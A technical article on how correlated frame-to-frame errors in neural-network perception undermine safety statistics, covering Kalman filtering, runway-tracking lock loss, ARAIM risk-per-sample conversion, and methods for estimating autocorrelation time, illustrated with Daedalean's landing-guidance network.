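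A single correct frame also resets the count. A system that is wrong on four frames, right on one and wrong on four more has no run of five errors, even though it was wrong on eight of nine frames. Whether the correct frame helps depends on how the software that receives the detector's output uses it. The failure rule therefore has to match that software, and it should specify a duration in seconds, because five frames last a quarter of a second at 20 Hz and a sixth of a second at 30 Hz.

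### What a filter assumes about its measurements

Most perception systems pass the network's output through a filter before anything acts on it. The usual choice for positions and speeds is a Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts the next value from a model of how the object moves, then shifts that prediction part of the way towards the new measurement. The gain is the fraction of the difference that this shift covers, and it is small when the filter is set up for noisy measurements. A tracker uses the same method to link detections of one object across frames and to keep estimating its position when detections are briefly missing.

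*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) treats a neural network as a sensor and lists the conditions its errors must meet for use in a Kalman filter. The report comes from a project that EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and the Swiss company Daedalean completed in 2021. The errors must have a mean of zero and a known covariance, and they must be uncorrelated with each other across time steps, with the random part of the motion and with the initial state. They need not be normally distributed, because the Kalman filter is still the best linear estimator when they are not.

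To see why correlation over time does so much damage, consider a position that wanders at random, measured with errors of variance σ², and a filter whose gain has settled at K. If the errors are independent, the filter's output has an error variance of Kσ², and the filter reports that variance. If neighbouring errors have a correlation φ and ρ(k) = φᵏ, the true variance of the output is

σ² · K/(2 − K) · [1 − K + (1 + a)/(1 − a)], with a = φ(1 − K).

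For φ = 0, the bracket equals 2 − K and the result is Kσ², as expected. With a gain of 0.1 and a measurement error of one metre (one standard deviation), the output error is 0.32 metres when φ = 0 and 0.74 metres when φ = 0.9. The filter removes two thirds of the independent noise but only a quarter of the correlated noise, because an error that persists for many frames looks like a real change of position.

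In both cases the filter reports an uncertainty of 0.32 metres, because it computes this figure only from the noise levels that the designer entered, not from the measurements. Errors beyond three reported standard deviations should occur on about 0.3% of frames, but with the correlated noise they occur on about 20%. Any later stage that relies on the reported uncertainty, for example to decide whether a gap in traffic is safe, will also underestimate the error.

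Engineers often check a filter by comparing each new measurement with the filter's prediction. If the network suddenly switches to the wrong line and stays there, the difference is large at first. But the filter moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards the false position on each frame, so after 22 frames it has moved 90% of the way. From then on the measurements agree well with the predictions, although both are wrong.

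Cima and colleagues distinguish two ways a large error can arise. The first is an isolated fault of the network, which changing a single pixel might correct. An error on the next frame is then no more likely than usual, and the filter can average the fault away. The second occurs when the system is in a region where training data were scarce or the task is harder, so the next frame is likely to be wrong too. They link these persistent errors to a lack of knowledge, which developers should reduce as far as possible. More training data would help with an unfamiliar type of runway, but probably not with a low sun that hides the runway altogether.

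They advise developers to examine the errors on subsets of the input space. Guarantees derived from test data cover the average over all inputs, which can be good even when performance in one region is poor. Where the mean error in a region is not zero, the developer should correct the training data. If that is impossible, they should identify the region, deal with it by other means, and then test statistically whether the mean error is zero elsewhere.

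Cima and colleagues also suggest estimating the network's uncertainty by treating successive images as repeated measurements of the same thing. This works only for the part of the error that changes between images. If ten consecutive outputs agree to within ten centimetres but are all two metres off, their spread does not reflect the two-metre error.

### Filtering and tracking in a landing system

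*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) tests these ideas on a camera-based landing system that Daedalean developed and studied with the US Federal Aviation Administration. A network estimates six numbers that describe how the runway lies in the image, a formula converts them into the aircraft's position relative to the runway, and a Kalman filter smooths the result. The filter uses only images, not motion sensors or the pilot's control inputs.

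To compare filters, Balduzzi and colleagues simulated two approaches that start three kilometres out. One descends straight along a 3° slope. The other swings about 200 metres to the side twice, on a slope that varies between 4.5° and 5.5°. At each time step they drew random errors from the distribution they had inferred from validation data and added them to the six true values. They repeated each approach 20 times.

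Without a filter, the six estimates had little bias and a fairly low spread, but the conversion turned these small errors into noisy position estimates. Altitude and sideways deviation were still fairly accurate on the straight approach but had very large errors on the curved one. A two-second Hull moving average, a weighted average designed to lag less than a plain one, reduced the noise but left some outliers in slope, altitude and distance on the curved approach. The Kalman filter greatly reduced the noise and left no large outliers on either approach.

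The simulation drew the errors independently for each frame, although Balduzzi and colleagues had measured autocorrelation times of about three seconds in real approaches. At the system's six frames per second, a plain two-second average covers twelve frames and reduces independent errors to 29% of their original size. If the correlation decays exponentially with an autocorrelation time of three seconds, the same average reduces errors only to 82%. The filters might still rank in the same order, but the improvement would probably be smaller. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation is significant and, for a complete analysis, propose finding its source, including it in the calculation or using filters designed for correlated inputs. Including it would take little extra work here, since the simulation needs random numbers and no new images.

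A second network finds the runway in the full camera image. Its tracker uses simple counting rules, so the effect of independence is easy to calculate. The tracker locks on to a runway after a set number of consecutive detections. If misses are independent and occur on 5% of frames, and the tracker needs five detections, locking on takes 5.8 frames on average, or just under a second. The tracker then extrapolates through missed detections and drops the track when the misses reach a limit.

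Suppose the network misses the runway on 10% of frames. Balduzzi and colleagues give the probability of losing the lock during a five-minute track as 0.016 if the limit is five consecutive misses, and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ if it is ten. Both values match the chance of such a run among 1,800 independent frames. The table repeats the calculation with the same 10% miss rate, but uses the two-state Markov chain to model persistent misses.

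| Chance that a miss is followed by another | Expected losses in five minutes, limit of five | Limit of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 0.016 | 0.00000016 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 7 |

With a persistence of 0.5, an average gap in detection lasts only two frames, a third of a second, but the chance of losing the lock at a limit of ten is about 16%, a million times higher than with independent misses. Raising the limit from five to ten reduces the expected losses by a factor of 100,000 if the misses are independent, but by a factor of less than two if they persist with probability 0.9.

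Balduzzi and colleagues also plot the mean time between lock interruptions against the miss rate, for limits of three to nine misses. The scale extends to 10¹⁸ seconds, longer than the age of the universe. Cloud or glare will interrupt a camera's tracking of the runway before then.

A similar problem affects the probability of never detecting a runway that is in view. In their calculation, this probability is small when the miss rate is low, and it falls steeply as the time in view increases from 8 to 33 seconds. More time gives the network more chances if errors are independent from frame to frame, but if haze hides the runway throughout one approach in a hundred, the probability of missing it cannot fall below 1%, however long the approach lasts.

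Balduzzi and colleagues distinguish random false detections from systematic ones. If false detections appear at random places, the tracker locks on to one only when several in a row line up. If they must fall within a small fraction A of the image to do so, and each frame has a false detection with probability p, the chance of n in a row is at most (Ap)ⁿ. A stretch of road that the network mistakes for a runway is a systematic error, and its detections line up on every frame. Balduzzi and colleagues exclude such errors from the formula and expect careful development to eliminate them. However, all the false detections in their flight tests were systematic, mostly because training data were lacking and the detector was set to avoid misses.

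The paper describes the tracking figures as an illustration. It assumes independence "for simplicity" and says that a complete assessment would replace this assumption. This caveat is right, and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ should not be quoted as the tracker's reliability.

### How satellite navigation converts risk per hour into risk per sample

Aviation engineers have already faced the problem of repeated, correlated exposures in satellite navigation. An aircraft's receiver computes its position and a protection level, a distance that the position error should almost never exceed. *Sequential ARAIM Evaluation Using Time-Domain Versus Frequency-Domain Error Correlation Bounding Methods* (2021) defines integrity risk as the probability that a system produces out-of-tolerance errors without timely warning. The integrity risk requirement covers an hour or a whole approach, but the receiver must compute a protection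 level for every sample.

According to *Sample Temporal Correlation Effect on PHMI*, the algorithm for Advanced RAIM, in which receivers check several satellite systems against one another, simply allowed each sample the full risk permitted for an aircraft's whole approach. That would be correct if the error stayed the same throughout the approach, because there would be only one chance to fail. If the error changes, there are several chances, and the total risk exceeds the limit.

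Milner, Pervan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Integrity and Continuity over Time in Advanced RAIM*, replaced this practice with a "number of effective samples", written N here. Blanch, Walter and colleagues (2022), in *Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm*, use it in the proposed algorithm. For the faults that the receiver monitors,

risk over the interval ≤ N × risk at one instant.

Their upper bound for N comes from the time to alert, the delay within which the pilot must receive a warning. An error is hazardous only if it lasts at least that long. If points are spaced across the hour at intervals equal to the time to alert, any hazardous error must cover at least one of them. The probability of a hazardous error during the hour is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities of an error at each point. This gives N between 360 and 450 for an hour and 25 for a 150-second approach.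 With N = 450, a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour becomes 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sample.

The sum of the probabilities is an upper bound whatever the correlation between the points, so using it doesn't require an estimate of the autocorrelation time. Knowing the correlation can only lower N, the effective number of samples. *Integrity Risk Under Temporal Correlation for Horizontal ARAIM* estimates N by simulating an hour of correlated errors many times and comparing the risk over the hour with the risk at a single instant. A case study in *ARAIM Temporal Correlation Effect on PHMI* used a different method and arrived at more than 1,700 effective samples. An N that large makes the limit per sample stricter, which widens the protection levels, and the system could no longer fully provide 99.5% availability for one type of horizontal guidance.

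This N is easily confused with n_eff, the effective sample size of a test. A cautious analyst assumes a small n_eff, because each independent sample in a test adds evidence, but a large N, because each independent sample in service is another chance to fail. If bursts of errors are rare, last ten frames on average and have lengths distributed as in a two-state Markov chain, an hour of 72,000 frames has n_eff = 72,000/19 ≈ 3,800 for estimating the error rate, but N = 72,000/10 = 7,200 chances of a burst. Using n_eff in place of N would understate the risk per hour by almost half.

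Satellite navigation engineers avoid the conversion when they test a receiver's algorithm. Blanch, Walter and Liu (2026) describe draft tests in *Testing Continuity and Integrity for Advanced RAIM and Similar Systems* in which each trial is one simulated hour. The algorithm fails the trial if the position error exceeds the protection level undetected at any time in that hour. The noise is correlated with a time constant of four seconds, which they chose as close to the worst case. With that time constant, an hour contains many effectively independent exposures, but the receiver cannot average out the noise because too few of them fall within the time to alert.

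Demonstrating a risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour directly would take more than 300 million trials. Nearly all the risk comes from satellite faults, whose probabilities are specified in the standards. Blanch and colleagues therefore simulate faults about 800 times more often than they occur and relax the limit by the same factor, to 8.3 × 10⁻⁵, which reduces the number of trials needed to about 380,000. In that many trials, an algorithm exactly at the limit would fail about 32 times on average, and one with twice the permitted risk about 63 times. A threshold of 45 failures gives a 1% chance of misjudging either algorithm.

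### What carries over to cameras

The argument with marked points works for any sensor. Suppose a driving function tolerates wrong output for up to five cycles of a 20 Hz sensor. If every fifth cycle is marked, there are 14,400 marked cycles an hour, and every run of five or more wrong cycles includes at least one of them. With a 1% error rate, 144 marked cycles an hour are wrong, so there can be at most 144 such runs, whatever the correlation. The true figure was 47 with a persistence of 0.9, so the bound is quite close when errors persist. For independent errors the bound is too high to be useful, but a developer who wants to rely on independence should have to demonstrate it.

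The 2022 algorithm's treatment of long-lasting faults also transfers. It gives the probability that a fault affects an interval of length T as R(D + T), where R is the rate at which the fault arises and D is its mean duration. The term RD covers faults already present when the interval begins. For example, a smear on a lens that appears once in 1,000 hours and stays for ten would affect 1.1% of one-hour drives and 1.0% of 150-second approaches, although an approach is 24 times shorter. Dividing the hourly figure by 24 would therefore greatly understate the risk per approach.

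Treating the whole hour or the whole approach as one trial is perhaps the most useful practice to copy, and it requires no model of the errors inside the trial. Recorded trials are harder to obtain than simulated ones, and they may not be independent. Blanch and colleagues can simulate 380,000 hours with independent random numbers, but recorded approaches may share a runway, an aircraft and the same afternoon's weather.

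The risk at one instant is also harder to calculate for a camera. The satellite calculation starts from an error model and specified fault rates and durations. Nobody publishes such figures for glare, dirty lenses or worn runway markings, and they would differ between networks. So a developer has to use the system's own recordings to estimate how often errors occur and how long they last.

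## Estimating the autocorrelation time from recorded errors

To estimate the autocorrelation time τ, the analyst measures the correlation between recorded errors at each lag and adds up the values to a cutoff lag. Stopping too early leaves out the long-lag correlation from slowly changing errors, which makes τ too small and the safety claim too strong, while stopping too late makes the estimate too noisy. Most of the methods below come from Markov chain Monte Carlo, where the analyst can run the simulation for longer if an estimate has not settled, but test drives and landing approaches are harder to extend.

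### Why the full sum fails

Let x̄ be the mean of the n errors. The measured autocovariance at lag k is

ĉ(k) = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ₊ₖ − x̄), with i from 1 to n − k,

and the measured autocorrelation is ρ̂(k) = ĉ(k)/ĉ(0). Since τ = 1 + 2Σρ(k), it seems natural to insert all n − 1 measured values. The result is exactly zero for any data. Deviations from the mean add up to zero, so the square of their sum is zero too. Multiplying out that square gives each squared deviation once and the product of each pair twice, which is n²/n times ĉ(0) + 2Σĉ(k).

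*A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* gives a formula for effective sample size that sums the measured correlations over all N − 1 lags, with weights (N − k)/N. These weights cancel the divisor N − k in the correlations. With the usual sample variance, the formula's denominator is then always 1/N, so taken literally it turns 10,000 samples into 100 million effective ones. A working program would have to stop the sum earlier.

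Knowing the true mean μ would not help, because the full sum would then be n(x̄ − μ)²/ĉ(0), which depends on a single squared deviation. Its average is about τ, but its standard deviation is about 1.4τ however long the recording is. Geyer (1992), in *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, attributes this to noise in the measured correlations, which stops depending on the lag when the lag is long. If the correlation decays exponentially and the recording spans 1,000τ, each ρ̂(k) has a standard error of about 0.02, and the full sum includes very many of these terms.

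### Sokal's window

The usual remedy is to cut the sum off at a lag M:

τ̂(M) = 1 + 2 Σ ρ̂(k), with k from 1 to M.

The physicist Alan Sokal suggested raising M one lag at a time and stopping at the first M that is at least cτ̂(M). *Autocorrelation analysis & convergence*, a tutorial for the simulation package emcee, uses c = 5. Physics papers that define τ as half the value used here use a c twice as large for the same window, so the c of 6 to 8 in *Dynamic critical behavior of the Swendsen-Wang Algorithm for the three-dimensional Ising model* corresponds to 3 to 4 here.

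If M is much larger than τ and much smaller than n, the relative standard error of τ̂ is approximately

√(2(2M + 1)/n).

With M = 5τ this is about √(20τ/n), so the relative standard error of the estimated τ is 14% for a recording that spans 1,000τ, 20% for 500τ, and 63% for 50τ. emcee's tutorial suggests that 50τ is often enough, but its simulations produce many series in parallel, 32 in the demonstrations, so the total is 1,600τ. Sokal recommended 1,000τ for his procedure. For a camera whose errors have a τ of two seconds, that is 33 minutes of recording under the same conditions.

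A window of 5τ is deliberately wide. *Dynamic Critical Behavior of the Chayes-Machta Algorithm for the Random-Cluster Model* (2011) derives the width that minimises the squared bias plus the variance for an exponentially decaying correlation. In the convention used here, that width is about (τ/4) ln(n/τ), or 1.7τ for a recording of 1,000τ. The Γ-method of *Monte Carlo errors with less errors* automates this kind of trade-off, and *Global Analysis of Nuclear Parton Distribution Functions using Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2026) still uses that method. *Schwarz-preconditioned HMC algorithm for two-flavour lattice QCD* uses a simpler rule, ending the window where ρ̂ falls below its standard error.

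The extra width gives only limited protection against slow components. Suppose 95% of the variance of a position error is jitter, independent from frame to frame, and the other 5% is drift with a time constant of 300 frames. The true τ is 31, but Sokal's rule stops at lag 10 and gives an estimate of 2, so the analyst overstates the effective sample size fifteenfold. With c = 5, the rule stops too early whenever the slow part carries less than about a tenth of the variance and the rest is independent noise. *Lifted Worm Algorithm for the Ising Model* (2017) describes a real case in which windows of 3 to 5 times τ gave estimates that were significantly too low.

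A plot of τ̂(M) against M is the best check. *A Python program for the implementation of the Γ-method* (2017) recommends looking for a plateau around the chosen window. In the drift example, the curve keeps rising past lag 10, and the autocorrelation drops at once but levels off near 0.05 instead of zero. Some series have no plateau. In *Critical Exponents, Hyperscaling and Universal Amplitude Ratios*, correlations decayed so slowly that the windowed estimates kept growing with c. Even at c = 20 to 30, they were smaller by a factor of two to three than estimates that extrapolated the tail.

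An analyst who knows how long the slowest errors can last may add an estimate of the correlation beyond lag M to τ. If that correlation decays with a time constant of T frames, the missing part of τ is about 2ρ̂(M)T. If a camera recalibrates often enough to justify a time constant of 30 seconds, or 900 frames, a remaining correlation of 0.02 adds 36 frames. *pyerrors* (2022), a paper on software for particle physics, describes an extension of this kind. For an upper limit, the analyst should use ρ̂(M) plus its standard error.

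### Geyer's initial sequences

Geyer's method does not need a factor c. The analyst adds the measured correlations in pairs, ρ̂(0) + ρ̂(1), then ρ̂(2) + ρ̂(3), and so on, and stops before the first negative sum. The estimate of τ is twice the total of the retained sums, minus 1. Noise sometimes keeps the sums positive for many lags and produces a bump, so the monotone version lowers any sum that exceeds an earlier one. The convex version also smooths the sums so that each drop is no larger than the one before.

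A theorem about reversible Markov chains, whose statistics are the same forwards and backwards in time, justifies the method. For these chains, the true pair sums are positive, decreasing and convex, so a negative estimate must be due to noise. With enough data, the method doesn't underestimate τ. The software documentation on RDocumentation repeats the reversibility condition, which every simulation in that package satisfies.

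Recorded perception errors need not meet this condition. For example, when the network locks on to the wrong line, a filtered position can jump and then drift back slowly, which looks different in reverse. If an error oscillates, for instance because the camera mount sways, the correlation turns negative after a quarter of a period. The method stops there and misses the negative values that would cancel the positive ones, so the estimate is too high, which is safe but requires more data than necessary. The estimate can also be too low when a test vehicle repeats a circuit and makes the same errors on every lap, because the correlation falls to zero and rises again one lap later, and the method leaves out the later peak.

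### Batch means and repeated blocking

Batch means avoid autocorrelations altogether. The analyst cuts the series into a batches of m frames, computes the mean error of each batch and compares the variance of these means, s_m², with the variance s² of the single errors:

τ̂ = m s_m²/s².

If the errors were independent, s_m² would equal s²/m and τ̂ would be 1. The method needs long batches because it leaves out correlation between errors in different batches. If the correlation decays exponentially, the estimate is too low by a fraction of about τ/(2m), or 5% for batches of 10τ. The method also needs many batches, because with a batches the relative standard error is about √(2/(a − 1)), or 32% for twenty. An estimate from a window of M lags is about as noisy as one from batches of 2M + 1 frames.

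Recommendations on batch length differ. Geyer, following earlier work, advises no more than 10 to 30 batches. Thompson (2010), in *A Comparison of Methods for Computing Autocorrelation Time*, divides a series of n frames into n^(1/3) batches of n^(2/3) frames, or about 22 batches of 464 frames when n is 10,000. Flegal and Kurtz-Garcia (2024), in *Implementing MCMC*, report that batch lengths proportional to n^(1/3) minimize mean squared error. These lengths grow much more slowly with n, which reduces noise but allows more bias. Longer batches are better for a safety claim, because underestimating τ is a worse mistake than overestimating it.

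Combining estimates from two batch lengths can also reduce the bias. Halving the batch length doubles the leading part of the shortfall, so subtracting the estimate for length m/2 from twice the estimate for length m cancels that part. For strongly correlated series, with a correlation of at least 0.95 between neighbours, Flegal and Kurtz-Garcia recommend subtracting the estimate for length m/3 instead. This deliberately overcorrects and makes the estimate noisier. In their simulations, intervals based on plain batch means stayed somewhat below the intended 95% coverage even after 200,000 steps. Coverage of the overcorrected intervals approached 95% from above once the series was reasonably long.

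The physicists Flyvbjerg and Petersen turned batching into a graphical method. The analyst replaces each pair of neighbouring values with its average, which halves the series, and recalculates the apparent variance of the overall mean as if the new values were independent. The analyst repeats this until few values remain. The apparent variance rises as long as neighbouring blocks are correlated and levels off once the blocks are much longer than τ. Dividing the plateau by the starting value gives τ̂. If the curve is still rising when only a few blocks remain, the recording is too short to estimate τ.

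### Fitting an autoregressive model

An autoregressive model predicts each error from the previous p errors plus fresh noise. The analyst calculates the p coefficients π₁, …, π_p from the first p measured correlations and obtains

τ̂ = (1 − Σ π_jρ̂(j))/(1 − Σ π_j)².

The order p can be chosen with AIC, a standard criterion that weighs the fit against the number of coefficients. For p = 1, the formula reduces to (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). *Graphical Comparison of MCMC Performance* (2010) explains that fitting the model avoids measuring correlations at long lags, because they can be calculated from the model.

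If the errors are strongly correlated and follow a first-order model, fitting that model gives a relative standard error of about √(τ/n), or 3% for a recording of 1,000τ, compared with 14% for Sokal's window. But a wrong model can cause a much larger error. In the earlier example of a 30 Hz camera in spells of heavy rain, a first-order fit gives a τ of 2.9 instead of 291. Sokal's rule would keep adding lags there, because the slow part accounts for half the variance.

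A related method estimates τ from the spectrum, which describes how the variance of a series is distributed over slow and fast fluctuations. With suitable scaling, the spectrum at frequency zero divided by the variance equals τ. No finite recording contains a fluctuation of frequency zero, so the analyst fits a straight line to the logarithm of the spectrum at low frequencies and extends it to frequency zero. Including more frequencies in the fit reduces the noise in the estimate but increases the bias if the logarithm of the spectrum is curved over that range.

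Thompson compared four estimators on seven series with known or approximately known τ, using stretches of 10 to 500,000 values. The autoregressive fit approached the true value fastest, followed by the initial convex sequence, batch means and the spectrum fit. The spectrum fit sometimes gave no result. Nearly all the short stretches led to underestimates, except on an oscillating series with a τ of about 2. On that series, the initial convex sequence never reached the true value, however long the series. Stopping the sum at the first zero of that series' autocorrelation would give a τ of about 20.

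The ranking may not hold for detection errors. Three of the seven series came from autoregressive formulas, which favours the autoregressive fit, and none was a series of rare 0s and 1s. Thompson also plotted only one estimate per method and length, so the plots give little information about how much each method's estimates vary. The choice of method matters less with long series. In a credit-risk simulation of 200,000 steps, Flegal and Kurtz-Garcia found average effective sample sizes between 1.7% and 1.9% of the series length for all the methods they tried.

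### A worked example

A two-state Markov chain generated the following 200 frames, using the decimals of π as random numbers. After a correct frame, a 0 makes the next frame wrong, and after a wrong frame, a 1 or a 2 makes the next frame correct. A burst of errors therefore starts with probability 0.1 and ends with probability 0.2, so the true values are one third for the error rate and 1.7/0.3 ≈ 5.7 for τ. The error rate is high so that a short series contains enough bursts.

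```
0000000000 0000000000 0000000000 0100000000 0000000001
1101111111 1100111000 1100001111 1100111100 0000001111
1000011110 0000011111 1111111111 1111000000 0000011000
0000000010 0001001000 0000011111 1111000000 0000111000
```

The series has 73 wrong frames, an error rate of 36.5%. The measured autocorrelation is 0.65 at lag 1, 0.41 at lag 2 and 0.28 at lag 3, close to the true values of 0.70, 0.49 and 0.34. At lag 20 it rises again to 0.20, although the true value is below 0.001. This rise is noise, but someone looking only at the plot could mistake it for a real periodic error.

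Sokal's sum reaches 7.5 at lag 22 and then declines. At lag 34 it is 6.79, and 34 exceeds 5 × 6.79 = 33.95, so the rule ends the sum there. The estimate is τ̂ ≈ 6.8, which gives n_eff = 200/6.8 ≈ 29.

The batch-means method splits the 200 frames into ten batches of 20, which contain 0, 1, 10, 11, 10, 10, 14, 3, 7 and 7 wrong frames. The ten error rates have a variance of 0.0534 and the individual frame errors have a variance of 0.233, so τ̂ = 20 × 0.0534/0.233 ≈ 4.6 and n_eff ≈ 44. Batches of 5, 10 and 40 frames give estimates of 3.0, 3.5 and 7.0, so the blocking curve has no plateau. Combining the unrounded estimates for lengths 20 and 10 gives 5.7, which matches the true value by luck.

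Neither estimate is precise. The error formula gives an error of 83% for the window estimate, about the same as with three batches, which is too large for a useful upper limit. Batch means do give a useful limit if they are independent and roughly normal, because (a − 1)τ̂/τ then follows a chi-squared distribution with a − 1 degrees of freedom. With nine degrees of freedom, this quantity exceeds 3.33 with probability 95%, so the upper 95% limit on τ is 9 × 4.6/3.33 ≈ 12.

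That limit is still too low, because batches of 20 frames are too short to capture all of a τ of 12. Correcting for the shortfall expected when correlation decays exponentially raises the limit to about 24, which leaves only eight effective samples, compared with the true number of 35. With a longer recording of 100 batches of 10τ each, the corrected limit would be only about 35% above the estimate.

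### Pooling short recordings

A test campaign usually yields many short recordings instead of one long one. To pool them, the analyst subtracts a common mean from all the errors, averages the products of deviations at each lag over pairs of frames within the same recording, and applies the window to the combined curve. The error formula holds approximately if n is the total number of frames and the recordings are independent.

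Dividing by n instead of the number of pairs would halve a one-minute recording's correlation at a lag of 30 seconds, because half the pairs are missing. Dividing by the number of pairs avoids this underestimate but makes long lags noisier. Joining the recordings end to end is also a mistake, because at a lag of ten seconds one pair in six would combine frames from different recordings, which usually lowers the correlation. If the pooled curve is still clearly above zero near the full length of a recording, the recordings are too short to determine τ, and the conservative choice is to count each one as a single observation.

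Subtracting each recording's own mean instead of the common mean can hide most of the correlation. A recording's mean follows its slow errors, so subtracting it lowers the measured autocorrelation by about τ/n at every lag, where n is the number of frames in the recording. For recordings of 10τ frames, the shift is 0.1, and Sokal's rule gives only about half the true τ. *Scale Setting and Topological Observables in Pure SU(2) LGT* (2019) multiplies the measured autocovariance by N/(N − 1) to remove the bias from the sample mean. This factor is correct for the variance of independent data, but it is far too small when τ is large, and multiplying cannot undo a downward shift.

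The worst case is an error that stays constant throughout a recording. Suppose the position error in each landing approach is a constant offset plus frame-to-frame jitter, where the offset varies between approaches with a standard deviation of one metre and the jitter has a standard deviation of half a metre. Subtracting each approach's own mean removes the offset, and the remaining errors look independent. If the common mean is subtracted instead, the correlation levels off at 0.8. The two choices are easy to tell apart in a plot, because subtracting individual means pushes the curve below zero at long lags. The common mean is the conservative choice, and if its curve levels off above zero, the differences between recordings need their own analysis.

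### Changing, missing and rare errors

Errors measured in metres often shrink as the aircraft or car approaches its target. If their standard deviation is 20 metres far out and 2 metres close in, a distant frame has a hundred times the weight of a near one in ĉ(k), and τ̂ reflects almost only the distant part of the approach. A plot of error against distance fans out when the spread changes in this way. Any trend in the average error also makes the autocorrelation fall very slowly. With enough approaches, the analyst can subtract the average error across approaches at each distance and divide by the standard deviation at that distance. Estimating τ separately for each range of distances and using the largest value is more conservative, provided that each range is long enough to show the correlation.

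When a recording has dropped frames, the analyst needs time stamps to estimate τ correctly. Suppose a 30 Hz camera randomly loses one frame in three and the analyst treats the remaining frames as consecutive. Converting the resulting τ to seconds at 1/30 of a second per frame makes it a third too short, and dividing the true duration by this τ overstates n_eff by half. The analyst should therefore pair frames by their actual separation in time. A histogram of the intervals between frames will reveal the gaps. If frames are missing because the system failed to produce an output in time, leaving them out removes real failures, so the conservative choice is to count them as wrong.

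With rare 0/1 errors, the precision of τ̂ depends on the number of bursts, and the window's error formula gives far too small an error. For B rare, independent bursts whose lengths are distributed as in a two-state Markov chain, the relative standard error is about √(2/B). The earlier example, with 10,000 frames, 100 errors and a τ of 19, had about ten bursts, so the relative error is about 45%, while the window formula gives 20%. If the plotted autocorrelation curve changes visibly when the analyst removes the longest burst, that is a sign of this problem. For isolated bursts, using the length of the longest one as τ is conservative relative to the estimate, but it doesn't account for longer bursts that didn't occur in the test. If the recording has no errors, ρ̂(k) is 0/0 and the data contain no information about τ for the failure event.

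Short or heavily corrected series can also produce a τ̂ that is below 1 or negative. In these cases, a plot of τ̂(M) rises and then falls as M increases. A true τ below 1 is unlikely for a camera at 30 Hz, so the analyst should set τ to at least 1 and look for the cause. *Online Causal Configuration for Networked Systems via Doubly Robust Steady-State Learning* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) replaces negative correlations with zero before summing. This prevents negative estimates but biases τ̂ upward, because negative noise no longer cancels positive noise. For 10,000 independent values and 500 lags, it would give a τ of about 5 instead of 1, which is conservative but understates the effective sample size about fivefold.

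### Estimates and confidence statements

Replacing n by n/τ̂ in the usual interval is a heuristic correction that treats τ̂ as the true value. Geyer tested this kind of interval on 200 simulated first-order series of 10,000 values with φ = 0.98, which gives each series about 100 effective samples. Intervals meant to contain the true mean 95% of the time did so in only 87.5% to 91% of the simulations. Coverage was lowest with 30 batches and highest with 10, even though Geyer had widened the batch intervals to allow for the small number of batches. These series were stationary and followed a simple model, so coverage will probably be worse on real recordings.

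Liu and Zhang, who study how to configure communication networks, make the same distinction. They use the estimated effective sample size only as a diagnostic. Their guarantee requires a separately calibrated lower bound on the effective sample size, along with validated limits on dependence and drift.

The analyst can turn the correction into a confidence statement by using an upper limit for τ and dividing the permitted error probability between that limit and the interval for the error rate. If the limit fails at most 2.5% of the time, and the interval fails at most 2.5% of the time when τ is below the limit, the combined procedure fails at most 5% of the time. A shorter method is to apply Student's t distribution to the batch means, which allows for the uncertainty in their variance. In the worked example, the ten batch means give an error rate of 36.5% ± 16.5 percentage points, compared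 with ± 6.7 points if all 200 frames were independent. The t interval is valid only if the batches are long enough to be nearly independent, and in the example they are rather short.

Neither procedure allows for slow errors that the recordings don't contain, such as those from a wet lens if every test drive was dry.

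## A measured case: neural network guidance for runway landing

In their assessment of Daedalean's landing system for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Balduzzi and colleagues derive a statistical bound on the network's average errors and also measure how long its errors persist (their autocorrelation times). The bound treats every frame as an independent draw, and they don't adjust it for autocorrelation, though they publish enough of the inputs for a reader to do so. At the system's 6 frames per second, the autocorrelation times amount to 16 to 21 frames, and adjusting for them makes the bound four to five times as wide. The FAA made the assessment public in May 2022, according to AVweb (2022).

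### What the network estimates

The system guides a pilot in daylight and good visibility, from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway. A first network finds the runway in a 12-megapixel image, and a second network receives a crop around the runway, scaled to 128 × 128 pixels. The bound applies to the second network, which estimates six parameters from each crop.

Two of the six numbers are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the vanishing point, where the runway's edges would meet if they continued into the distance. Three are angles, named inclination, left-right and bisector, which describe how the runway lies in the image. The last is the distance in pixels from the vanishing point to the threshold, the near end of the runway. Together with the runway's width, which comes from a database, these numbers determine the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway.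 The width is needed because a wide runway far away looks the same as a narrow one nearby.

The network also predicts the uncertainty of each estimate. Dividing an error by its predicted standard deviation gives the normalised error, so an error of 12 pixels with a predicted standard deviation of 10 pixels becomes 1.2. If the predictions are right, normalised errors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and about 68% of them lie between −1 and 1.

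### The data and the validation sets

Daedalean collected more than 200,000 real images at 14 airports in Europe and the United States, and trained annotators marked the runway in each one by hand. The developers added 30,000 synthetic images. A recorded approach lasts about 90 seconds, or 540 frames, so the real images amount to roughly 370 full approaches. About 85% of the images went into training.

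The developers kept six sets of about 2,000 images each for validation. The table gives the results for two of the parameters partway through training, so these results illustrate the differences between the sets but do not describe the final network.

| Validation set | Threshold distance, median error (pixels) | Threshold distance, 95th percentile (pixels) | Vertical vanishing point, share of errors within one predicted standard deviation |
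|---|---|---|---|
| Random real frames | 1.6 | 18.3 | 73% |
| Random synthetic frames | 0.8 | 7.1 | 88% |
| Whole approaches, Buochs | 1.1 | 31.9 | 81% |
| Whole approaches, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 54% |
| Whole approaches, Brno | 5.8 | 51.6 | 23% |
| Runways never seen in training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 23% |

The random real frames are the weakest test. Balduzzi and colleagues expect about the same performance on them as in training, because the camera may have taken such a frame a fraction of a second before or after a training frame. The three sets of whole approaches avoid this problem, although the network has trained on other approaches to the same runways. Only the last set tests the network on new runways, and the median threshold error there is three times Brno's and ten times Florida's.

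The sets are large enough to reveal gross differences between runways, but if the developers kept every frame of an approach, a set of 2,000 images comes from fewer than four approaches.

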